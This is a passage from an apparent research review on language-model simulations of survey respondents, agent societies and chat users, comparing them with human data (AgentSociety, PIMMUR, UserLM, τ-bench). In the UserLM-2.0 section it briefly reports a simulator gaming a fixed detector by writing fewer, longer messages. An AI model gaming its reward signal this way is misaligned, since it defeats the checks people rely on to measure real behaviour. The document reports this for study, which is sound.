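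$$\tilde p \propto p^{1/\tau}, \qquad \tau = 0.15$$

If the model gives "yes" a 60% chance and "no" a 40% chance, this changes the chances to about 94% and 6%. Two independent answers from that person then agree 88% of the time instead of 52%. Finally, the program adjusts the answers to match the totals for each party in a real survey.

Bang and colleagues compared this method with the alternatives when all were at 90% of the human level of consistency. In all six combinations of two open models and three surveys, their method came closest to the real correlations. For Qwen on the survey they used for development, the error was 1.65, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative and 1.10 between two samples of real people. With GPT-6.1 Sol, their method did best when the program matched overall totals, but an alternative did better when the program matched totals for each party.

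The new method convincingly repairs the correlations, but it needs totals from a real survey that asked the same questions. It also doesn't make the agents better at representing individuals, because the program assigns the quirks at random. The simulated public may contain the right number of Democrats who dislike taxes, but it can't be used to identify which Democrats do. Reactions also remain exaggerated. News-style messages moved real people by 0.10 standard deviations on average, but they still moved simulated people by 0.31 to 0.48 under the new method.

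### Flattened groups

Within each party, the simulated people's answers varied 41% to 91% as much as real people's. Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson argued in 2025 that language models that replace human participants can misportray identity groups more generally, and can flatten them by treating their members as more alike than they are. Flattening is worse than an ordinary loss of accuracy if a researcher included a group specifically to hear its range of views.

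Anthis and colleagues suggest how a persona prompt might cause this. Telling a model that it is a 40-year-old Hispanic man may steer it towards what such men write, but also towards what other people write about ethnicity. Instruction tuning may make this worse by rewarding the model for guessing that the person is typical of the group.

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models' answers with responses to ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models' answers for each group were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer, so the item-mean objection applies to groups as well as to individuals. Accuracy was lowest for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. The Dutch study found no large gaps between groups, but it compared people only by gender, age and household stage.

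Ratto found that models shrink the differences between groups on some topics and exaggerate them on others, so a researcher can't repair the results by stretching every difference by the same amount. The Pew Research Center report *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) found simulated respondents especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. One of its chapters, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), found that simulated respondents also tend to exaggerate differences between groups and make some answers look nearly universal.

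### Polls without respondents

Simile, which Park co-founded, and Aaru already sell simulations of how people will respond, and Gallup announced in 2026 that it was researching the technology. Verasight, a polling company, published four of its own tests of simulated respondents in June 2026. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, conclude that simulated respondents can't replace real ones in any way they have tried. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so this conclusion suits its business, and the tests didn't cover Simile's or Aaru's products. But Verasight published its prompts and question wording, and its general result agrees with Pew's and Ratto's.

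For the most ambitious test, Morris and colleagues took 1,000 people from census records and used statistical models to give each a likely party, ideology and past vote. GPT-5.4 then estimated how likely each person was to choose each answer to 16 questions. The average error was 6.6 percentage points. The error was 2.1 points for approval of President Trump and 1.8 for which party people would support for Congress, close to the error of a real poll of 1,000 people. It was 12.8 points for how much people had heard about the American strike on Venezuela, which happened after the model's training.

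The simulation thus did best on questions that pollsters ask all the time, where clients need it least. Using 5,000 agents instead of 500 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Adding current news to the prompts made most answers worse, because the agents treated the national picture in the news as an instruction and all shifted their answers towards it.

Errors within parties were larger, at 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans, and the simulated answers within each party were too close to an even split. Bang and colleagues found the opposite. A likely reason is that Verasight's program predicted party, ideology and past vote with separate models, which could produce Democrats with a Republican's voting record. Bang and colleagues copied these facts from real people, so the combinations were real.

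Elections test synthetic surveys and real polls against a result that neither side can adjust afterwards. According to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, synthetic survey data had a root mean square error of 8.3 points on the margin in 14 Senate races, compared with 6.4 points for polling averages from the same day. With only 14 races, that gap could easily be luck.

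## Whether groups of agents behave like groups of people

Agents in a simulated town or social network respond to each other, so one agent's mistake becomes part of what the next agent reacts to. This doesn't happen in a simulated poll, where each agent answers separately. Researchers who build simulations of interacting agents often report emergent behaviour, meaning group patterns such as herding or polarisation that arise from the interactions without being programmed into the agents. Even if every agent imitates a person well, researchers need data on groups of people to find out whether people would produce the same patterns.

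### Small errors and shared habits

A simulation can be accurate about nearly every person in a group and still be badly wrong about what the group does. A thought experiment that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978 shows how. In a crowd of 100 people, one will start a riot alone, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on up to 99, so eventually all 100 riot. If a simulation gets one person slightly wrong, so that the one who needed one other rioter needs two, it predicts a single rioter instead of 100.

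A simulation can also fail when it gets the average right. The people in this crowd need 49.5 other rioters on average, but if every agent needs about 50, nobody starts. Simulations risk this failure because their agents usually all run on the same language model. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, call the result an "average persona". Training a model to predict text rewards common responses, so its agents cluster around typical behaviour whatever personas they are given. In a game where each player tries to guess two-thirds of the average guess, GPT-4 favoured the same numbers as people (33, 50 and 66) but chose other numbers much less often than people did.

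Some group patterns don't depend on variety among the agents. Schelling's segregated neighbourhoods appear even when all the agents follow the same rule, and a version with language models reproduced them. A researcher therefore has to know whether a pattern depends on variety and, if it does, check whether the agents vary enough. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 prominent simulation studies, of which 14 compared their results with human data. All 14 checked averages, but only nine checked the spread of behaviour, and seven of those nine found less variety among agents than among people.

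Agents that run on the same model also share its habits. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players do well if both cooperate, but each is tempted to betray the other. One study that Wu and colleagues cite found that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 kept forgiving partners who betrayed them up to 30% of the time, while another found models that never cooperated again after a betrayal. The studies used different models and prompts, so how readily a society of agents forgives may depend on which model the researcher uses. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) report in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, the published version of their review, that agents on a simulated Reddit followed other users' early likes and dislikes more than people do.

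Errors also affect later turns in a group of two. Once an overly polite simulated Ruth accepts a wrong answer from the shop's assistant, the rest of the chat is one the real Ruth would not have had.

### What 10,000 agents were compared with

Some researchers have responded to the limits of small simulated towns by building much larger ones. *AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator in which more than 10,000 agents move around a city, earn and spend money, and send each other messages. Each agent has a profile, emotions and needs such as hunger or safety, which determine its plans for the day.

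The simulator produced five million interactions, but few of them were messages between agents. An agent's typical day has about 492 interactions, of which 466 are requests for information about its surroundings and only nine are messages to other agents. At those rates, five million interactions include about 92,000 messages. The experiments were also smaller than readers might expect from the five million total. The one on a hurricane used 1,000 agents, and one on environmentally friendly travel used 200.

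The hurricane experiment has the best comparison with human data. It simulated Columbia, South Carolina, during Hurricane Dorian in 2019, and gave the agents weather updates as the storm approached. The share of agents who travelled fell from between 70% and 90% to about 30%, then recovered. Piao and colleagues plotted the agents' daily trips against real movement data for the same nine days. Both fell and rose at about the same time, with some differences at the height of the storm.

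This is real evidence, but it covers one storm in one city. A single rule that agents stay home in a hurricane would also produce a dip, and Piao and colleagues don't compare the simulator with such a rule. The experiment is also a poor test of group behaviour, because an agent can decide to stay home without any influence from others.

The other comparisons are weaker. In an experiment on universal basic income, each agent received $1,000 a month, and their spending rose and their depression scores fell. Piao and colleagues report that this resembles the results of a real trial in Texas, but they compare only the direction of the effects, and agents given extra money were likely to spend more anyway.

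The polarisation results include no human data. Agents discussed gun control, and one group received only messages that opposed their own views. In that group, 89% became more moderate and the other 11% switched sides, so every agent moved towards the messages it received. It is hard to believe that people would all do the same. The result looks more like the agreeableness that led Isabella to accept other agents' ideas for her party.

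Piao and colleagues published the work in the journal *iFuture* in July 2026, and they still write in the abstract that the outcomes align with "real-world experimental results". One pair of similar curves and some effects in the expected direction are not enough to support that claim. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, gives the main argument for such simulators, which is that many of these experiments would be "unethical, impractical, or outright impossible" to run on people. That also means there are no human results to check those simulations against. Confidence in the simulator has to come from similar cases where a human result exists, and so far AgentSociety has few of those.

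### Six ways to get the expected result

A group pattern can also come from the design of the experiment. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) sets out six conditions that a simulation should meet before researchers use it to draw conclusions about human groups. It then assesses 576 studies from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. The last column of the table gives the share of studies that met each principle, excluding those with too little information to judge.

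| Principle | What it requires | Example of a violation | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality or values | Agents differ only in their names and numbers of friends | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to what other agents do | One agent reads that ten others chose answer A, but the ten don't exist | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents keep and update what they have learned | Agents pass on a rumour by rewording the last message, and retain nothing | 83.5% |
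| Minimal-Control | Prompts don't push agents towards the expected result | A prompt tells agents to show confirmation bias | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Agents can't tell what the experiment is about | A prompt labels everyone as friend or enemy, which gives away the theory | 37.7% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data on people | Researchers compare the results only with a mathematical model | 36.1% |

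Only 14 of the studies (8.9%) met all six principles. Scores for Profile and Interaction are high partly because the criteria are easy to meet; giving each agent a job title is enough to satisfy Profile. The Memory criterion is arguably too strict, because any simulation with a single round fails it, even if the human experiment also had only one.

To test Unawareness, the researchers gave six recent models the instructions from each study and asked what the experiment was about. The models identified the purpose in 65.2% of cases. The rate was 84% for games and social dilemmas, which are common in textbooks, but only 8% for simulations of crowd movement. Older models scored 50.8% in a pilot review. The pilot covered only 39 papers, so the two overall figures aren't strictly comparable, but it makes sense that models with more knowledge of social science would identify more experiments.

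A model that recognises an experiment doesn't necessarily behave differently as a result, but psychologists take seriously the possibility that people do. In a 1959 study, the expected effect appeared only in participants who could say what the experimenter was looking for.

The same six models judged whether the prompts steered agents towards the result, and flagged 50.6% of them. This figure is much less reliable. The strictest model flagged 72% and the most lenient 27%, and the models agreed only moderately with human judges on a small sample. The models also tended to flag ordinary personality descriptions, which the human judges considered legitimate. Steering is clearly common, but half is a rough estimate of how many prompts do it.

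### Five experiments, run again

The researchers behind *The PIMMUR Principles* also reran five published experiments with the flaws removed, which is more convincing than counting violations.

One experiment on how fake news spreads used a prompt telling agents that humans often show confirmation bias and that they should do the same. With this instruction, 56% of agents came to believe the news, compared with 33% without it. Some false claims stopped spreading altogether without the instruction. Agents used elementary geography to reject news about hurricanes at the equator, and in nearly all runs every agent disbelieved it within five rounds. Removing the instruction makes the experiment fairer but not necessarily more realistic, because many people don't know where hurricanes form. Aher and colleagues had the same problem with simulated participants who all knew the melting point of aluminium.

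Another experiment tested balance theory, which predicts that groups of three settle into stable patterns, such as two friends siding against a common enemy. The original prompt told agents who was friends with whom, and 60.7% of the groups ended up balanced. Some agents cited the theory in their reasoning. When agents had to work out the relationships from conversation, the figure fell to 34.4%. An agent with two friends who disliked each other would typically remark on the awkwardness and stay friends with both.

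In a game of telephone, 15 agents passed a message along a chain. The original prompt told them to be as accurate as possible. Without that instruction, the message drifted faster, and its drift was statistically indistinguishable from that of agents told to be as inaccurate as possible. This reverses the original finding that agents pass on messages faithfully. But people playing telephone usually try to repeat the message, so the instruction is reasonable if the simulation represents the party game and a flaw if it represents gossip.

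The herd effect, in which agents change their answers to match the majority, also shrank. In the original design, an agent read how many others had chosen each answer. When it had to learn their opinions in a discussion instead, it changed its answer less often, and under some conditions the effect disappeared.

The last experiment's result held up when it was rerun. The experiment tested whether a growing social network develops a few very popular members, as many real networks do. Originally, each newcomer saw how many friends everyone had, whereas agents in the rerun chose friends after talking to them. A few members still had far more friends than the rest, and the distribution of friends had a similar shape, although the rerun used 300 agents instead of 2,500.

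So design choices produced or inflated four of the five effects. The researchers selected experiments that violated the principles and had public code, so this isn't an estimate of how many findings in the field would fail. The reruns show that the original results depended on the prompts. But they didn't collect new human data, so they don't show whether agents who stay friends with both sides of a quarrel behave more like people than agents who follow balance theory.

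### Adding one component at a time

A better way to validate a simulation is to start with a group experiment on people, see what it takes for agents to reproduce the results, and then use the same agents to predict something new. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025) did this with GPT-4o for two published experiments.

In the first experiment, one participant (the observer) watches someone with $10 refuse to share any of it, and can pay $2 to take $6 away from that person. Another participant then decides how much money to entrust to the observer. The amount triples, and the observer chooses how much to give back. People entrusted more to observers who had punished the selfish person, and those observers did return more.

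Cross and colleagues began with a basic agent that summarised events, assessed the situation and made a decision. All of these agents punished, so there were no non-punishers to compare them with. Adding 40 different personas produced both punishers and non-punishers, and the punishers returned more money, as in the human study. But the agents entrusted similar amounts to both groups. They favoured punishers, by 22%, only after Cross and colleagues added a step in which the agent considers what others are thinking and how they might respond.

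The second experiment was about cooperation in groups of four. Each player gets 10 points and decides how many to put into a common fund, which the researchers double and divide equally. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with 20 points. A player who keeps everything while the others contribute gets 25, and the others get 15. Participants played six rounds of the basic game, six in which they could send future partners notes about a player, and six in which they could also vote to exclude someone from the round. The human data showed six main effects:

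- Contributions were higher with gossip than in the basic game.
- They were higher with gossip and exclusion than in the basic game.
- They were higher with gossip and exclusion than with gossip alone.
- They fell over time in the basic game.
- They fell over time with gossip alone.
- They rose over time with gossip and exclusion.

The agents from the first experiment reproduced three of these six results. They contributed more when gossip was possible, but exclusion made no further difference, and their contributions didn't fall over time in the basic game. Prompting them to consider their emotions didn't help. With a prompt to think strategically about long-term earnings, they reproduced five of the six, although contributions with gossip alone stayed flat instead of falling. The final agents still reproduced the main results of the first experiment.

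This is careful work, and the early failures are useful evidence that GPT-4o wasn't just repeating the published studies. If it had been, the basic agents should have done better. But Cross and colleagues tried several designs and kept the one that fitted, so the result of five out of six shows how well they could fit the data, not how well the agents predict. The prompt about earnings also comes close to violating the Minimal-Control principle, because human contributions fell without anyone telling the players to think about maximising their income. However, the prompt was the same in all three versions of the game, and contributions still fell in one and rose in another.

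The most important test of a simulated group is whether it predicts what groups of people will do. When Cross and colleagues made punishment anonymous, the share of agents who punished fell from 64.8% to 48.9%. They interpret the drop as the part of punishment that people do for their reputation, and the rest as moral conviction. When they added a group discussion before each round of the cooperation game, contributions rose by about 7%. Both predictions are plausible and agree with earlier research on people, so GPT-4o may have learned them from its training data. Cross and colleagues had not yet tested either prediction on human participants. Since simulated effects are often the wrong size, the direction of these predictions is more likely to be right than the percentages.

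### An old problem and a modest use

Long before language models, critics of agent-based models complained that a researcher could get almost any result by choosing suitable rules. Others who tried to replicate the models almost never could, and some findings turned out to result from software bugs.

Larooij and Törnberg argue that language models make group results even harder to interpret. Nobody can fully trace why a model produces a given answer, and the model's random variation, stereotypes and knowledge of published studies add to the difficulty.

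Some traditional models were useful because they matched detailed data on a real population, and others, like Schelling's, because they were so simple. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that simulations with language models currently have neither advantage. Cross and colleagues partly address the lack of simplicity by adding and removing components to show which ones matter. But people don't necessarily use a component just because GPT-4o needs it to behave like a person.

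Checking that a result is stable is also expensive. In Larooij and Törnberg's example, 100 agents with ten interactions in each of 100 steps require 100,000 calls to the model. At June 2025 prices, one run cost $5 with a cheap model and $100 with a better one. Testing two settings at ten values each, with ten repetitions, takes 1,000 runs, which would cost $5,000 or $100,000 (the paper gives the larger figure as half a million, apparently by mistake). Cheaper models would solve the cost problem but wouldn't make the agents more like people.

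Wu and colleagues argue that critics and enthusiasts both expect the wrong thing from social simulations. In their view, simulations are meant to find possible patterns and suggest hypotheses, as Schelling's model did without reproducing any real city. When simulated agents get a group's average behaviour right but vary too little, Wu and colleagues would accept claims about the group's general pattern, but not about exact proportions or what happens to any single agent. Anthis and colleagues made a similar case for using simulations in pilot studies.

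The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In the first version of their review, Larooij and Törnberg questioned whether the field could ever move from early experiments to rigorous modelling. They still express that doubt in the published version, but end by suggesting that these simulations may be most productive as creative tools for developing early ideas.

That seems right, provided someone follows up on the ideas. If the prediction about group discussion is wrong, researchers can find out with a few dozen volunteers. But AgentSociety also recommends its simulator for evaluating public policy, where the people living under the policy would discover the mistake. Even for exploration, a simulation is worth running only if its suggestions are better than the ones researchers would have had without it. Hewitt and colleagues could measure this for survey experiments because they had a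 large collection of human results. Testing simulated societies this way would require a similar collection of group experiments, preferably ones that aren't in the models' training data.

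## Simulated users compared with records of real conversations

Researchers have millions of records of people talking to AI assistants, though large collections of group experiments are hard to find. Much of the work on user simulators relies on WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT that began in 2023. The enlarged release, *WildChat 4.8M Full*, holds about 4.7 million conversations and runs to the end of July 2025. A researcher can give a user simulator the task that a real user had, let it talk to an assistant, and compare its messages with the real user's.

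PRISM is much smaller but includes more information about its participants. The 1,500 people, from 75 countries, described themselves and how they wanted AI to behave, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models from 2023 (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *PRISM-X*).

### Why an assistant writes unlike a user

Most user simulators are assistant models playing the user. Instruction tuning trains them to write complete, polite, well-organised text, and they tend to keep writing that way when they play someone else. Typing takes effort, so real users leave things out, make mistakes, and add details when the reply shows that the assistant needs them. They also stop replying, often without saying whether they got what they wanted.

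*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with the real users in 1,000 conversations, each about a single task. The real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. GPT-5.2 wrote 659 when told to be "a human user", and 2,102 when given a persona that suited the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes.

The personas also made the simulated users talk too much about themselves. Liu and colleagues compared the kinds of personal information that real and simulated users revealed, on a scale from 0 (identical patterns) to 100 (no overlap). Adding the persona raised GPT-5.2's score from 58 to 92, and the other two assistants' scores also rose. More information about a person usually helps an agent answer survey questions, but here the simulator mentioned too much of it in conversation.

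Role-played users are also too polite. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), polite expressions such as "please" and "thank you" appeared in 39.2% of simulated customers' messages and 19.9% of real people's.

Kirk and colleagues compared simulated users with the people they were meant to imitate. They brought back 530 PRISM participants for new conversations and had GPT-4o play each of them in the same experiment. A language model rated both sets of messages from 1 to 10. Real people averaged 7.28 for naturalness, and their simulated versions averaged 2.27. For flattery and needless agreement, real people averaged 1.18 and the simulated versions 3.41.

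The simulated participants also tended to choose general policy topics, such as universal basic income or remote work, while only the real people brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, or news from after GPT-4o's training. The assistants gave simulated users more flattering and more opinionated replies, so a developer who tests an assistant this way is partly measuring behaviour that real users wouldn't see.

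### Guessing a stranger's next message

In *Real or Robotic?*, Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2024) made an early large comparison of simulated users with real ones, using conversations from WildChat. They showed a model a user's first message and the chatbot's reply, and asked it to write the user's next message or indicate that the user would have left. They ran nine models with 46 prompts on 2,000 English conversations, then compared the output with the real messages on 21 measures of vocabulary, grammar, meaning and style. For example, they checked whether the simulator wrote longer messages where the real user had.

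The match between simulated users and real conversations was weak for every model, and changing the prompt affected it more than changing the model did. The worst prompt was one of those designed to override the assistant's usual politeness.

Ivey and colleagues also asked twelve people to guess what a user would type next after seeing one exchange. These people did no better than the models on vocabulary, meaning or style, so much of the weak match between simulated and real users comes from the difficulty of the task. They did better than the models on grammar and on predicting when the user would leave. The models continued the conversation between 87.1% and 98.6% of the time, and all of them predicted endings worse than random guessing.

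The simulators were best at imitating real users who wrote like assistants, with a first message that was long, polite and free of typing errors. They fail to imitate customers such as Ruth, who types "lamp broken".

### Training a model on the user's side

If an assistant model simulates users poorly because of its training, an obvious remedy is to train a model on what users write. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flipping the Dialogue* and released the fine-tuned simulator as UserLM.

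The researchers started with 478,498 English conversations from WildChat. Many were near-copies, including one prompt template that appeared in as many as 81,196 conversations, and removing these left 384,336. They kept each user's conversations together when dividing the data so they could test the model on users whose conversations it had not been trained on.

GPT-4o then read each conversation and wrote a short summary of the user's aim. If someone had asked for five beautiful sights in Algeria, GPT-4o wrote that the user wanted recommendations of places to see there. Naous and colleagues needed the summaries to direct the simulator to a chosen task, but left out the details because the simulator would otherwise just repeat them.

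The next step gives the paper its title. Developers normally train an assistant to predict its reply to a user's message. Naous and colleagues reversed the roles and trained UserLM to predict the user's message instead. If $g$ is the summary, $u_k$ the user's $k$-th message and $a_k$ the assistant's reply to it, training raises the probability

$$p(u_k \mid g, u_1, a_1, \dots, u_{k-1}, a_{k-1})$$

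The model generates the opening message from the summary alone. After the assistant's last reply, the correct output is a special token that ends the conversation. A conversation with two user messages therefore provides three training examples, one for each message and one for the ending token. The whole training set provided about a million examples.

The larger version, UserLM-8b, started as a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and no instruction tuning. Training took 227 hours on four graphics processors, which is little computation by the standards of the field.

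### Perplexity

To see how well UserLM predicts real users' wording, Naous and colleagues used perplexity, a standard measure of how surprising a model finds a text. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

A model that gives every token in the text a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10. Lower is better.

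UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 7.42 on the users' messages in PRISM, which it had not trained on. The best of the other models, a Llama assistant with 1 billion parameters, had 20.80. These figures correspond to typical probabilities of about 13% and 5% per token, respectively. The comparison didn't include GPT-4o. A UserLM the same size as the Llama assistant had a perplexity of 10.33, so training on user messages roughly halved the perplexity even without a larger model.

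This is good evidence that UserLM has learned how users write, but perplexity only measures how well the model predicts each next token of a real conversation. The model never has to continue from its own earlier messages. Perplexity and tests of behaviour can also rank models differently. USP-8b, an earlier fine-tuned simulator, had a perplexity of 30.16 on PRISM, worse than the small assistant's, but it behaved much more like a user.

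### Tests of behaviour

Naous and colleagues therefore tested six aspects of the simulators' behaviour:

- **Varied openings:** how few words the simulator's first messages have in common.
- **Copying:** how much of the wording comes straight from the summary of the user's aim.
- **Leaving:** whether the simulator ends a conversation where the real user did. The score, called F1, is high only if the simulator catches most of the real endings and adds few false ones.
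- **Human style:** how confident Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, is that a person wrote the first message.
- **Keeping to the role:** the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. A simulator fails if it answers.
- **Keeping to the aim:** the assistant can't answer a question, such as who sang a certain song, and suggests another topic. A simulator fails if it goes along with the suggestion.

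All scores are out of 100, and higher is better except for copying.

| Test | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | USP-8b | UserLM-8b | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied openings | 66.10 | 74.42 | 94.37 | 94.55 | 94.01 |
| Copying | 9.66 | 7.68 | 6.33 | 2.69 | 1.68 |
| Leaving | 15.31 | 1.38 | 21.31 | 63.54 | – |
| Human style | 0.04 | 3.31 | 77.73 | 80.21 | 90.15 |
| Keeping to the role | 80.20 | 38.85 | 98.05 | 93.95 | – |
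| Keeping to the aim | 88.70 | 70.95 | 97.55 | 94.65 | – |

GPT-4o simulated users poorly, even with a prompt describing them as lazy, prone to typing errors and likely to spread information over several messages. It almost never ended the conversation, and in most tests of whether it stayed in the user's role, it went back to answering questions like an assistant.

UserLM's results are impressive on the tests that have a human figure for comparison. The last two tests have no such figure and assume that an ideal user always sticks to the original question. Some real people would change the subject, so a simulated user that scores 94.65 could be too stubborn.

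### Whether better assistants make worse users

Naous and colleagues report that better assistants are worse at simulating users. GPT-4o kept to its role about half as often as the weaker GPT-4o-mini, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant had a higher perplexity on PRISM than the 1-billion-parameter one (36.29 against 20.80). A more helpful assistant may be more likely to keep acting as an assistant when it is meant to play the user.

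The pattern is less consistent than this suggests. The paper's text says GPT-4o beat GPT-4o-mini on only two of the six tests, but the scores show that each won three. The two Llama assistants also won three each.

Results from newer models weaken the claim further. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared 24 simulators with WildChat users. They had a language model describe how each user behaved, grouped similar descriptions, and measured how differently real and simulated users were spread over the groups. Among the role-played simulators, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to real users, ahead of smaller models from the same companies. Both were also closer than UserLM-8b on coding tasks, though UserLM-8b was the closest on writing tasks.

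| Simulator | Distance from real users, coding | Distance from real users, writing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| A matched set of other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |

All the simulators still differ greatly from real users. In the coding conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to imitate terse, businesslike users and produced too many greetings and thanks. Some of the test conversations may have been in UserLM-8b's training data, which would have given it an unfair advantage.

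Naous and colleagues found better evidence that assistant training itself makes models worse at simulating users. They trained a second UserLM-8b in the same way, but started from a Llama model that was already instruction-tuned. Its perplexity on PRISM was 27.25 instead of 7.42, and its score for human style fell from 80.21 to 56.54. Since only the starting point differed, this supports Aher and colleagues' suspicion that such training made their simulated participants so well informed, and Park and colleagues' suspicion that it made their townspeople so polite. However, the instruction-tuned version kept to its role and aim slightly better.

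### A realistic user or a forgetful one

For the paper's best-known result, Naous and colleagues took 65 tasks, either maths word problems or short Python programs, and had each simulator bring every task to a GPT-4o assistant ten times. The assistant solved 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They conclude that assistants struggle with realistic users, and that tests with role-played users fail to show this.

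But an assistant will also fail if the user leaves out part of the problem. To check how much the simulators passed on, Naous and colleagues divided each task into separate pieces of information and had another model mark which ones came up. They broke down the results by type of task.

| | Maths, GPT-4o as user | Maths, UserLM as user | Code, GPT-4o as user | Code, UserLM as user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
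| Information passed on | 97.1% | 76.5% | 79.1% | 76.6% |
| Tasks solved | 85% | 46% | 70% | 63% |

Every piece of information in the maths problems was necessary, but UserLM left out nearly a quarter of it. No assistant can reliably solve a word problem with a number missing. Judging from the overall scores, maths made up about a third of the tasks but accounted for roughly 12 of the 17 points lost. Much of the overall drop may therefore come from missing information. Looking only at the conversations in which UserLM mentioned everything would show how much.

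The coding tasks are better evidence for realism, because both simulators passed on similar amounts of information and the assistant still did 7 points worse with UserLM. But UserLM added demands in 45.5% of the coding conversations, such as a name for the function or a ban on certain built-in commands. Real users have such preferences too, but the tests checked the original task, so an assistant could score lower for following an added instruction.

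In this experiment, the researchers also discarded any UserLM message longer than 25 words, because long messages tended to give away the whole problem. This rule was partly responsible for UserLM's habit of revealing a task bit by bit. They stopped UserLM from ending the conversation, which was one of the things it did most like a person. No real users attempted the 65 tasks, so nobody knows whether 57.4% or 74.6% is closer to the truth.

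A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026), confirms that forgetting is a serious problem. UserLM-8b conveyed only 64.2% of what its tasks called for. Real users conveyed 96.0%, but this figure is bound to be high because the researchers derived each task from what the user had said. The share of the task given in the first message, which is more informative, was 56% for real users and 70% to 77% for the two role-played simulators in this comparison.

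Forgetting matters especially in customer service, where UserLM later did poorly and where one missing order number can end the conversation. An assistant trained with a simulated user that forgets would also be penalized for failures it couldn't have prevented.

Gul and colleagues tried to fix this with UserLM-2.0. They took a fine-tuned simulator and trained it further, rewarding it for conveying the whole task, ending the conversation at the right time, and fooling a detector that distinguishes real users from simulated ones. They had to retrain the detector every 25 steps. When they left it unchanged, the simulator soon learned to fool it by writing fewer and much longer messages, which made it less like a real user.

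The researchers then counted a conversation as usable if it conveyed at least 80% of the task, ended properly, had no obvious faults, and was classified as real by at least one of three detectors. By this standard, 46.2% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were usable, compared with 13.0% for UserLM-8b, 6.7% for GPT-5.6-Sol (a 2026 OpenAI model playing a user), and 80.2% for real conversations. This is a large improvement, although the test closely resembles what the researchers had trained UserLM-2.0 to do. A detector trained specifically to recognise UserLM-2.0 gave its conversations an average chance of only 9.4% of being real.

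### What chat records leave out

Chat records contain little information about the users. *WildChat* gives a state, a country and a hashed IP address, but not the person's job, age or experience with computers. PRISM has detailed profiles, but its participants didn't come to use a chatbot the way most people do. They came from a paid research panel, and the researchers asked some of them to discuss their values or a controversial topic.

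The records also don't include what the users wanted. Naous and colleagues gave their simulators aims that GPT-4o had guessed from the conversations. If a user stops typing, the record looks the same whether the person was satisfied, gave up, or left for an unrelated reason.

Knowing a user's goal isn't enough to know how they will pursue it. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, argue that a simulator given only a goal falls back on a generic user. They describe the task and the person's habits separately, have simulators re-enact the conversation, and revise the description wherever the simulated behaviour differs from the real user's. One round of revision raised the average rating for faithfulness from 3.41 to 4.93 out of 10, and ten rounds raised it to 6.10. The raters were language models, and the revisions drew on the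 same conversations that the simulators were meant to reproduce, but the gain suggests that ordinary summaries leave out a lot.

Old conversations are also a doubtful guide to how people use today's models. Ai2 says it collected the original WildChat data with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The models in PRISM had instructions to keep their replies under 50 words. People's follow-up messages depend on the assistant's mistakes, and newer assistants make different mistakes. The enlarged WildChat includes 122,921 conversations with OpenAI's early reasoning models, but Gul and colleagues point out that its users were only chatting. The records don't show people giving an assistant access to their files or checking work it has done on its own.

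Finally, a record contains the user's response to only one version of each reply. If the shop's new assistant offers Ruth a replacement shade instead of a refund, her old chat can't show what she would have said. Researchers can still check whether simulated users are generally as brief or as impatient as real ones, but they need real people to use a new assistant to find out whether simulated users judge it correctly.

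## Benchmark tests repeated with real people as the users

Some benchmarks for AI assistants have fixed tasks and automatic scoring, so researchers can replace the simulated user with a person, keep everything else the same, and see whether the score changes. Two teams did this in early 2026 with τ-bench, a popular test of AI customer service. In both studies, people behaved quite differently from the simulated customers, and the AI mostly did worse with people. An earlier study of tutoring and writing was more favourable to simulated users, partly because it mainly tested whether ratings from simulated conversations ranked assistants in roughly the same order as people's ratings did.

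### A water bottle, a pet bed and an office chair

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In each task, one language model plays the customer. The program under test is a service agent, a language model that chats with the customer and can look up and change records in the company's database. The service agent has the company's rules but can't see the simulated customer's instructions, and the customer can't see the database.

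In one task the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or only the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know how much each would save. The instructions also include the line "You are in debt and sad today, but very brief."

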